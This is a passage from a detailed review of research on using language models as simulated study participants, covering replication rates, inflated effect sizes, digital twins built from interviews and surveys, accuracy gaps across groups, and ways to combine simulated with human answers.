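In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which left too little variation to analyse. One study compared the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but 1,026 of 1,030 simulated participants called themselves as conservative as the scale allowed and the other four were moderates. In another, every simulated participant preferred a kiss from a film star to $50. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered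 questions of taste and opinion as if they had one right answer.

GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of the other eight studies, one fewer than the human replications in Many Labs 2. Its effect sizes were much less realistic. In one study, people judged a more expensive gift from a cheap category, such as a costly scarf, to be more generous than a less expensive gift from an expensive category, such as a cheap coat. GPT-3.5 gave the same result, but its effect was about 12 times as large as that in Many Labs 2, with a Cohen's d of 9.25 compared with 0.78.

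GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and later models rarely fail so completely. However, GPT-4o gave the same sort for every simulated participant in five of the 28 card-sorting studies, and newer models still produce inflated effects.

### How less variety makes an effect look bigger

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. A simulation can therefore get both averages exactly right and still exaggerate the effect if its answers vary too little. In an invented example, a bank shows 40 customers one version of a security message and 40 others a second version, and asks each customer to rate their trust in the message from 1 to 7. It then simulates the test with a model.

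| | Customers | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, version A | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average trust, version B | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's d | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| p-value | .14 | below .001 |

Version B leads by half a point in both columns. But the simulated customers hardly differ from one another, so their standardised effect is three times as large and highly significant, whereas the real customers' result could easily be due to chance.

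If the bank used the simulated effect of 1.0 to plan a study, it would need about 17 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For the real effect of 0.33, it would need about 143. A study with 17 per version would detect the real effect only about 15% of the time, and the bank might conclude that the wording made no difference.

The p-value in the simulation column shows only that the model's answers to the two versions really differ. Its 80 answers are not evidence from 80 people. The bank could make almost any difference significant by generating more answers, without learning anything more about its customers.

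A model can inflate an effect by exaggerating the gap between the averages as well as by reducing variety. Lewis and Sauro cite a 2024 paper in which Almeida and colleagues replicated eight studies of moral and legal reasoning with four models. The models tended to exaggerate human effects, which Almeida and colleagues attributed partly to reduced variance.

### More than 150 experiments repeated with models

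Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran the largest replication of this kind in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* They picked 50 articles at random, ten from each of five psychology and management journals, and repeated the experiments in them. Participants in these experiments read a short scenario and answered questions about it. The first version of the paper used GPT-4 on 154 experiments, and the current version covers 156 experiments and three models.

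| | GPT-4 alone, 154 experiments | Three models, 156 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 76% | 73–81% |
| Interaction effects replicated | 47% | 46–63% |
| Size of effects compared with people's | 1.4 times | 2–3 times |
| Null results that became significant | 72% | 68–83% |

A main effect is a simple difference, such as people trusting version B more than version A. An interaction is a difference that depends on something else, such as version B helping new customers but not existing ones. UX teams often need to know about interactions because they design for several groups at once. GPT-4 got the direction of an interaction right in 68 of 110 cases (62%), compared with about half for random guessing.

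It is not clear that a good simulation should reproduce main effects at such a high rate. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers tested findings from 164 published social science studies on new or independent data, and only about half held up. If some published results were flukes, a simulation that behaved like people would fail to reproduce them too. The two projects used different studies, so their rates are not directly comparable. But Cui and colleagues compared the models only with the original results, so we can't tell how many of the replicated effects would appear in a new human sample.

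The null results are more worrying. If an effect doesn't exist, a test at the usual threshold should find one only about 5% of the time. Some of the original studies were probably too small to detect real effects, but that is unlikely to explain why the models found effects in around 70% of cases where the original studies found none. Cui and colleagues suggest that models may amplify weak effects or produce false positives. A team checking that a change makes no difference, such as dropping a help text, should expect a simulation to find a difference anyway.

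The sample also favoured the models. Cui and colleagues left out experiments that involved personal experiences, physical measurements, group work or long periods, because a model can't take part in them properly. They had to adapt about a third of the prompts, for instance by describing a picture in words. GPT-4 replicated 69% of main effects in those experiments and 80% in the rest. Replication was less likely on sensitive topics such as race and ethics, which Cui and colleagues think may reflect the values developers train into models.

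### Predicting which treatment works best

Cui and colleagues had the model answer as one participant at a time, while Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 more as a forecaster. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a survey experiment, randomly assigned groups see different material, such as two versions of a message, and then answer the same questions. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond and compared its answers across conditions.

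The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier working paper on the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of .85, based on slightly different numbers of effects and participants.

A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects well, but their sizes can still be wrong. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4's predictions were similarly too large, at around twice the real effects according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper. A charity could therefore use such a model to choose the most promising of ten appeals, but not to decide whether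 the winner is worth the cost of printing.

The model's correlations were lower for the 606 effects in 15 megastudies, each of which tests many treatments at once, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

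The choice of model has also mattered a great deal in forecasting. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked 119 experts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to predict the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' forecasts correlated .87 with the results, GPT-4's .89 and GPT-3.5's .07.

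These results look much better than those from the preference tests, where GPT-4.1 picked people's favourite design about half the time. One likely reason is that the experiments were mostly in words, while the designs were images. Another is that a treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so GPT-4 could get it right without reproducing how people within each group disagreed. A UX team therefore can't use the strong correlation to judge whether simulated answers vary the way people's do.

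### Had the model already read the results?

Contamination is a particular risk with published experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023) proposed that neither the prompt nor the training data should contain results from the experiment being simulated, but acknowledged that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on a huge amount of text.

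Cui and colleagues argue that contamination was not a serious problem in their replications, because most of the articles were behind paywalls and GPT-4 could not give specific details of several when asked. But abstracts and press coverage are free to read and usually contain the main finding, so a model might have learned an experiment's result without being able to recall details such as its sample size.

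Ashokkumar and colleagues had a better test, because some of their experiments were neither published nor publicly posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high for those experiments, and the model can't have recalled their results. It may still have known older research on the same ideas, because many new experiments apply a familiar effect to a new topic. Using older research to forecast new results is fair, but it suggests that the model would be least reliable at predicting behaviour that nobody has written about.

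*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, similarly argues that the important question is whether they can simulate entirely new experimental designs. A UX team is relatively well placed to test a model because it can use its own past studies, which are usually unpublished, although the model may have seen the live website.

Researchers can also change the wording of a published study. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits that greatly changed the meaning, and found notable differences between the models' and people's responses to the edited texts. In an invented example, "He reported a stolen card" becomes "He used a stolen card". People would judge the man very differently, but a model that relied on the overall similarity of the two sentences, or on a memorised answer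 to the first, might give similar answers to both.

One of the models was Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments and presented in *Nature* in 2025. That training should have given it a good chance of passing. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check any model against human responses for every new application. They also make the broader claim that models do not simulate human psychology. This is compatible with the forecasting results, because a model can predict many outcomes without arriving at them as people do.

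However, training on human responses appears to help with variety. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and brought a model's predictions 26% closer to the distribution of human answers. The improvement was 71% when the model trained on some conditions of a study and predicted the others. This second approach requires human answers from the same study, so it would suit a team that has tested two versions of a page and wants a prediction for a third.

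### Asking for words instead of ratings

Market researchers have tried to solve the variety problem by changing how they ask the question. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, in which a total of 9,300 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. Seven of the nine researchers work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and the other two at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products. Both companies have an interest in the method's success.

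When asked directly for a rating, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. GPT-4o scored .26 on a measure of similarity based on the largest gap between its cumulative percentages and people's, where 1 means identical.

They then let the models answer in a sentence or two, such as "I'd probably buy it", and converted the text into a rating. To do this, they wrote a reference statement for each of the five points on the scale and used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how similar the answer was to each statement, subtracted the lowest similarity from all five, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

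Suppose an answer has similarities of .30, .33, .40, .50 and .47 to the five statements. Subtracting .30 from each leaves 0, .03, .10, .20 and .17, which add up to .50. The answer therefore counts as 6% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 34% of a 5. Maier and colleagues divide answers this way because, they reason, a sentence rarely corresponds to exactly one rating. They averaged the percentages over six sets of reference statements.

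The method raised GPT-4o's score from .26 to .88 and Gemini's from .39 to .80. But the spread of ratings can be realistic even when the simulated shoppers are all alike. In the table below, the human ratings are invented but have the same average as in the real surveys, 4.0. In the last column, every simulated shopper gives the answer from the example.

| Rating | Shoppers | Every simulated shopper answers 3 | Every simulated shopper writes the same sentence |
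|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 35% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| Match with shoppers | 1 | .25 | .94 |

A panel of identical simulated shoppers would score .94, because the conversion spreads each answer over the scale. The simulated shoppers in the study had different ages and incomes and gave varied answers, but the score can't show how much of the spread came from the shoppers and how much from the conversion.

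When the researchers left all demographic details out of Gemini's prompts, its distribution of ratings matched the human one even better, at .91, but the model became much worse at telling which products people liked. Average human ratings were close to 4.0 for every product, so a model could match the distributions by giving every product mildly positive ratings.

The ranking of products is therefore the more useful test. The researchers measured how well the 57 products' average ratings correlated between two halves of the human sample (the split-half ceiling), then divided the model's correlation with people by that figure. If the two halves correlated at .70 and the model reached .63, for example, it would score 90%.

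| | Ranking of products, as a share of the human ceiling |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct ratings | about 80% |
| GPT-4o, sentences converted with reference statements | 90% |
| Gemini, the same method with demographic details | 92% |
| Gemini, the same method without them | 50% |

GPT-4o's few ratings of 2 and 4 already contained most of the information about which products people preferred, so the method improved the ranking of products much less than the distribution of ratings. Demographic details mattered far more here than in the card sorts, where adding them made no measurable difference. The simulated shoppers reproduced some effects of age and income, such as people with money worries being less likely to buy, but were less accurate for gender and region.

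Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work on other surveys. On a different question, how relevant the product was, the method reached 82% of the ceiling with Gemini, while a simpler method, in which the model rated its own sentence, reached 91%.

The simulated averages were also more spread out than the human ones, because the models rated unattractive products lower than people did. Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since people tend to be polite about everything and a wider range makes weak ideas easier to spot. The wider spread resembles the inflated effects in the psychology experiments. It does no harm if a company only wants to drop the worst ideas, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know how much less a weak product would sell.

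They suspect that the method works because people discuss products like toothpaste so much online, and warn that it will not produce valid preferences where such discussions are scarce. An MSc thesis at the London School of Economics, *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, found a similar gap between countries when it compared three models with 600 people in the United States and Egypt on their approval of public policies. The models were considerably less accurate for Egypt. They reflected the overall pattern of approval, but their results on single questions were mixed. Making the prompts more or less detailed had little effect.

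### A simulation repeated with people

Most of these studies began with human results and tried to reproduce them. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou did the reverse, starting with simulated users as a team might if it used a model to pilot a product.

The product was a tool that summarises articles and learns how its user likes the summaries written. Each user had an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers, and edited each summary to suit it. One version of the tool learned nothing, another saw the user's last five edits as examples, and a third kept a written list of the user's preferences. The researchers measured how similar each summary was to its edited version, assuming that a better tool's summaries would need less editing.

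With GPT-4o as the user, both learning versions beat the basic one after a single edit, then stopped improving for the rest of the 20-article simulation. In the experiment with 30 people, the version that learned from examples showed no significant improvement over ten articles. The version with the list did improve, but the researchers doubt that the tool caused this, because everyone who used it apparently just cut sentences. That version's longer loading times may also have driven away the more careful participants. The researchers concluded from the human experiment that learning brought no benefit, contrary to the simulation.

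Gröner and Chiou attribute this mainly to how GPT-4o edited. Its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, so one example was enough for the tool to learn it. For the children's audience, its texts averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people, and were easier to read. Their vocabulary was also less varied, though length probably explains some of that difference, because longer texts repeat more words. GPT-4o also rewrote summaries that were already suitable unless the researchers first asked whether a summary needed changing.

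Here each simulated person's behaviour varied too little, and so did behaviour across the group. Someone editing ten summaries gets tired, changes their mind and lets things pass, and a tool that learns from edits has to cope with that. GPT-4o does not get tired, so the tool's task was easier than it would be with real users.

The human results are also weak evidence. Only 8 to 13 people used each version of the tool, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, either for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged. Participants could have left a summary unchanged because it was good or because they didn't bother to edit it.

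The simulation may have influenced the human result. Because GPT-4o's scores stopped changing early, Gröner and Chiou cut the number of articles for human participants from 20 to ten. If a tool needs longer to learn the habits of someone who edits inconsistently, ten articles may have been too few to show that learning.

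## Simulating particular people from interview and survey data

Describing the sample did not improve the simulated card sorts, and removing persona details barely changed the simulated design votes, but those descriptions, like most of the personas described so far, contained little to distinguish one resident from another. A council could give a model much more detail, such as a two-hour interview with Ana or her answers to earlier surveys, and ask it to respond as Ana. Researchers call the result an interview-based agent or a digital twin.

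### Interviews with invented people

The easiest way to add detail is to invent a customer and interview the model in that role. In a 2024 comparison by the Nielsen Norman Group, a UX consultancy, simulated users said they had finished every online course they took, while real users had not finished all of theirs. A team designing a course website needs to know why people drop out, and the simulated interviews would not have shown that anyone did.

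Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2025), in *Simulacrum of Stories*, had 19 qualitative researchers repeat their own interview projects with a model as the interviewee. The researchers found the model's accounts surprisingly familiar at first, but as the conversations went on, they found that the answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that the people being imitated have no say in whether or how they take part.

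*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a Korean study that simulated in-depth interviews and reproduced people's opinions in part, but not their personal experiences. This makes sense because a model can infer what a 40-year-old nurse is likely to think about online courses, but it can't know, unless she says so, that she gave one up in the third week when her shifts changed.

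### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an automated interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and moving on to current issues. To create an agent for each person, the researchers gave a model the full transcript in its prompt, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person. The agents and the people then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

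The agents gave the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. But people are not perfectly consistent either. When they took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own first answer 81.25% of the time. The researchers treated this as the most that an agent could achieve and divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The often-quoted claim that the agents were 85% accurate comes from this score, which is measured against how consistently people repeated their own answers. The score is a fair way to allow for human inconsistency, but it is easy to misread, because the agents still gave a different answer from the person on nearly a third of the questions. Even without the interview, agents scored 0.71 when they knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and 0.70 when they had a paragraph the person had written about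 themselves. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between the score from demographics alone and a score of 1, which would match the person's own consistency.

The current version of the paper repeats the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds agents that also have the person's answers to other survey questions.

| What the model had | Same answer as the person | Share of the person's own consistency |
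|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The transcripts stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, the model can guess that someone who mentions studying full time has no workplace supervisor. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A conversation of about 25 minutes would therefore have provided roughly three quarters of the full interview's improvement in accuracy over demographic facts.

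Interviews and survey answers also made the simulated sample as a whole more realistic. The spread of the simulated answers was 70% of the human spread with demographic facts alone and 87% with both interviews and survey answers. In five psychology experiments, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the real one with demographic facts alone and 4.9 times as large with both, which is still too inflated for planning a study's sample size.

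The agents did worst at predicting people's choices in five games involving money, where participants could, for instance, share a sum with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. None of the prompted agents, even those given the interview, predicted these choices more closely than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's stated values but not how they act when they have something to gain. UX researchers have the same difficulty with human participants, who may describe using a website one way and then use it another way.

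### Digital twins answer new questions

The General Social Survey asks about topics that people discuss in a long interview about their lives. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested agents on questions much further from the data used to build them. They note that a start-up based on the interview agents has raised $100 million, so there is commercial pressure to use the method before anyone has tested it widely.

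The researchers worked with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. They gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes.

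They scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = .83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | .748 | .20 |
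| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
| Random answers, no model | .629 | .00 |

The twins scored .75 on accuracy, compared with .73 for a model given no information about the person and .63 for random answers. Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer.

The correlation shows whether the model can tell people apart. The 500 answers helped here, but a correlation of .20 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variance between people. The researchers did not adjust this figure for human inconsistency, as Park and colleagues did with theirs, but it would still be low if they had. If people's answers correlated at .8 with their own answers on another day, the adjusted correlation would rise only to .25.

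Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while a twin might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the twin puts the two people in the right order.

The two projects seem to contradict each other partly because they calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the agent's across many questions. Suppose most of the council's residents like the parks and dislike the parking service. A model given only this information will rate parks high and parking low for both Ana and Ben. Its answers will correlate with each of theirs, but the council still won't know which of them is angrier about parking. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people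 on one question, which tests whether a model can capture such differences.

Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the model's default than to the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by .25 on average from its person's answer and by .18 from that of a model with no persona. Park and colleagues found the same for agents given demographic facts, but agents given interviews and surveys were closer to the person. Their best agents matched the person 73% of the time and a model with no information 64% of the time. The newer model may explain some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much success. More likely, the survey questions were closer to the information the agents already had.

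The twins' averages were not very reliable either. They differed from the human average by .35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking only ten people, which overstates the twins' accuracy, since a random sample of five would typically miss by about as much.

Some of the errors had a consistent direction, and several would matter to a team designing digital products. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than people were, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a well-known experiment, probably because of contamination. They showed no default effect in a new experiment.

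### Right totals from the wrong people

A simulation can reproduce a group's overall distribution of answers without reproducing any individual's answer. In this invented example, ten residents and the agents simulating them answer a question about how they would report a pothole.

| Resident | Resident's answer | Agent's answer | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Website | Website | Yes |
| Ben | Phone | Website | No |
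| Chloe | Website | Phone | No |
| Dev | App | Website | No |
| Ed | Phone | App | No |
| Fay | Website | Website | Yes |
| Gus | In person | Phone | No |
| Hana | Website | App | No |
| Ian | Phone | Phone | Yes |
| Jo | App | In person | No |

Both columns contain four people who would use the website, three who would phone, two who would use the app and one who would go to the council office, but only three of the ten agents match their resident. Assigning the agents' answers to residents at random would also give three matches on average, because (4×4 + 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1) / 10 = 3, so the agents predict individual residents' answers no better than chance.

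The council could still use the totals to decide how many people should answer the phones, but the simulation could mislead it about who phones. If Ben, Ed and Ian are the three residents over 70, everyone in that age group phones, but the simulation shows only one of them phoning. The council might conclude that older people are happy with the website and close the phone line.

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found much the same pattern in a real product test at Adobe. They recruited 51 American office workers who used documents every day and asked them about their work in a recorded interview. The workers then rated four ideas for AI tools, such as one that turns documents into audio, and rated them again three days later. GPT-4o answered the same questions in each worker's place. It was given either relevant interview passages and basic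 facts such as job title, the basic facts alone, or no information about the worker.

The table shows how often the answers were identical and how far the distribution of ratings was from people's. The distance is the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, but the question about how likely the worker was to recommend the tool used a scale from 0 to 10.

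| | Identical answers | Distance, 1–7 scale | Distance, 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, three days later | 45% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Agents with interviews | 30% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Agents with basic facts | 26% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Agents with no information | 26% | 1.06 | 1.68 |

On the 1–7 scale, the distribution of the interview agents' answers was almost as close to people's original answers as the distribution of people's own second answers was. On the 0–10 scale it was more than twice as far away, and the interviews had hardly helped. Individual accuracy was poor throughout. The agents given no information almost always answered 6 on the shorter scale and 8 on the longer one, and they matched people's answers about as often as the agents given basic facts did. The three kinds of agent did not differ significantly on several measures of individual accuracy.

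Wang and Siu suggest that teams could use such agents to screen early ideas. Matching the pooled ratings of four ideas is not enough for that, because a team needs to know which of the four ideas people prefer. The researchers estimate that a concept test costs $12.50 with a person and $1.27 with an agent, but each agent first needed a 90-minute interview, which costs $37.50 at the study's rate of $25 an hour. An agent would therefore save money from the fourth test at the earliest.

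In their written feedback on the audio tool, people and agents raised the same broad themes. They liked the idea of listening to long documents while commuting, and they worried about accuracy and privacy. But about 30% of people rejected the tool outright, one of them because it worked only on a phone and they did their work on a computer. Only one agent was comparably sceptical. Unlike the agents, people were also sometimes confused about how the tool worked. A design team that read only the agents' answers would have learned what to improve, but not how many people didn't want the tool at all.

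### How much detail helps

Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and interviewed them with an automated interviewer, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. They then simulated the sample with no information about the participants, with demographic personas, and with demographics plus the interview transcripts.

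Simulating 996 people with demographic personas produced about three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model once for the overall percentages. Giving the model each person's interview transcript halved the loss of variety, but the distribution was still less accurate than when the model was asked once for the percentages. Asking for the overall result also worked better in the card sorts.

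Changing the question helped more. The researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of making each persona choose one, which reduced the error by 35% to 48%. Personas that have to choose tend to pick the same answer, as they did in the design votes, whereas probabilities keep the less popular answers in the total. But if this reduction applied to the demographic personas, their error would still have been more than one and a half times that of the single question. Reweighting the answers to match the population did not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

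The method that reproduced the distribution of answers worst was among the best at identifying the most popular answer, so a team that checked only the most popular answer, as with the first clicks, could choose the wrong method. Prolific earns money from recruiting participants, so this result suits the company, but it fits the independent evidence.

Giving a model people's personality scores appears to increase the variety of its simulated answers more than their accuracy. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, gave 177 people a questionnaire covering 91 psychological traits and attitudes. GPT-4o then answered as each person, either from demographic facts alone or from those facts plus the person's scores on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness.

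Adding the scores made the simulated answers vary much more, but mostly not in the ways that the real people's answers did. Averages moved only slightly closer to people's, and the correlations between people and their personas rose modestly. Some of this gain was probably easy to achieve, because personality scores should predict closely related traits, as a score for anxiety-proneness predicts how much someone worries. Stojanov also found that the typical error fell mainly after averaging several answers from the same persona, which takes several times as many prompts.

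### Groups that the models predict less well

An average over everyone can hide large errors for particular groups. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins of survey respondents in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

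Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) had warned about the second problem in a paper on how models "flatten identity groups", which found that simulated members of a group differed from one another less than its real members did. This lack of variation within groups can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of older residents and 40% of younger ones want a phone line, and a model gives nearly every persona its group's typical answer. The simulation might then show 95% and 5%. If the groups are the same size, the council's overall figure is still correct at 50%, even though the figures for both groups are badly wrong.

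More data about each person can narrow these gaps, but not always. Park and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between the best and worst predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts and 5.2 with interviews and survey answers, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. The 2024 version of the paper reported that interviews reduced the difference in accuracy between racial groups, but in the current version the difference was 1.8 points larger with interviews alone than with demographic facts. Even with all 500 answers, Peng and colleagues' twins were still more accurate for people who were richer, better educated and politically moderate.

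All these samples were American. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a test on the European Social Survey in which mentioning the country in the prompts raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −.03 to .52. Most of the variation between countries was still unexplained, and results were much better for some questions than for others.

Apart from the thesis in which models did worse for Egypt than for the United States, there is less evidence from outside Europe and North America. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a review of 25 studies, which found that some simulations were faithful for certain outcomes while others distorted groups or deviated across cultures. The interview agents might do better, since a transcript would contain what a person from Cairo said, but Park and colleagues collected all their data in English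 and leave open whether the method works in other languages and cultures.

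## Combining simulated and human participants

A model given a person's two-hour interview and earlier survey answers still answered differently from that person on more than a quarter of questions. Several companies sell simulated answers as a replacement for human ones, but many researchers would use them only alongside a human study, and some object to simulating participants at all. Statisticians have developed a way to combine a few human answers with many simulated ones.

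### Replacing people

Two of the best-known claims that simulated participants can replace people involve Qualtrics, a large survey company, and Aaru, which sells simulations. Lewis and Sauro report that Qualtrics trained a model on millions of survey responses. In the company's own tests, the model's answers to attitude questions varied and correlated more like people's answers than a general chatbot's did. The consulting firm EY used Aaru's system to repeat a 3,600-person global survey about wealth. EY reported strong agreement with the real answers, and the simulation took one day instead of six months.

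The best argument for these products is that they are more specialised than general chatbots. Fine-tuning on human responses has improved predictions of social science experiments, so a model trained on millions of private responses may well do better than GPT-4o did in the card sorts. But outsiders can't check this, and Lewis and Sauro had seen no peer-reviewed publications that used either platform. The companies could remove much of the doubt by publishing simulated results before a human survey begins, because a model can't have learned answers that nobody has given yet.

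Researchers often show that a model matches people on some questions, then rely on it for related ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They argue that it can't guarantee correct results even if the model is usually right, because its mistakes may be concentrated in one group of people.

Suppose the council has 500 older and 500 younger residents, and 300 of the older and 200 of the younger ones want a phone line. A model predicts 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but its 100 errors are all for older residents who want the phone line. The predictions therefore show 40% support in both groups, and the real gap of 20 percentage points disappears. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation, also with 90% accuracy, in which a regression on the predicted labels was off by about 30%. Its 95%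 confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a well-known simulation of American voters in which simulated and real answers correlated at .90 or more overall, but at only about .02 among political independents in 2020. A company that needs only a rough overall figure might accept this risk, but one that wants to compare groups of customers can't.

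### Using a simulation as a rule of thumb

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic would use simulation to support human studies rather than replace them. In *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), they review 182 studies and group the problems under four headings: cognitive differences from people, distorted answers, misleading believability, and contamination. Using different models, prompts and personas had brought only modest improvements. They suggest thinking of simulated participants as "heuristic-like", like a rule of thumb that is quick and often helpful but sometimes wrong.

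Lewis and Sauro's smaller review of 12 peer-reviewed papers had similar results, with nine encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. This count gives every finding equal weight, and the papers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Only one paper concerned UX research, and it covered interviews. Four of the five findings on correlation were encouraging, but most of those on averages and variety were discouraging, so models seem better at ranking things as people do than at reproducing the actual figures.

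Teams could use such rankings to decide what to test first, but they should not test everything that looks significant in a simulation. Suppose the council has 100 ideas for rewording its pages, and ten of them would help. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to about 80% of main effects and produced effects in about 70% of cases where the original studies had found none. At those rates, eight of the ten useful ideas and 63 of the 90 useless ones would look significant. Only 11% of those 71 ideas would work, compared with 10% of ideas chosen at random. The original studies may have missed some real effects, so the true rate of false alarms is probably lower. The council would still do better to rank the ideas by the size of the simulated effect and test the top few with residents.

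*From Prompts to Users*, a diploma thesis (Jirásková, 2026), recommends choosing between simulated and human participants by type of task. Jirásková considers simulated participants most useful for tasks that draw on knowledge, such as checking whether content is clear, analysing navigation and comparing designs, and least suitable for questions about emotion, trust, accessibility or long-term use. The distinction is sensible, but the first-click and preference tests show that knowledge isn't enough for some of the knowledge tasks. A model can explain why a menu label is vague, much as an expert reviewer would, and still be wrong about how many people will click it.

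Another use doesn't depend on the model being right about people. *Validating language models as study participants* (Hullman, 2025) suggests asking a model to invent data under different assumptions before a study begins. The council could ask for card sorts in which half the residents group pages by urgency and half by department, then check whether its planned analysis would reveal the split.

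The main objection to using simulated participants in a supporting role is that the human study may never happen. In May 2026, User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* surveyed 150 researchers. Of these, 47% were sceptical of synthetic users, 24% were cautiously optimistic and 17% were opposed. Nearly 80% worried that colleagues would trust the findings too much, and about 63% said their team had no guidance on using them. The company sells access to human participants and recruited partly through its own newsletter, so the sample may be more sceptical than the profession as a whole. The lack of guidance is still a concern, because using simulated results as a rule of thumb is safe only if someone decides beforehand when to check them.

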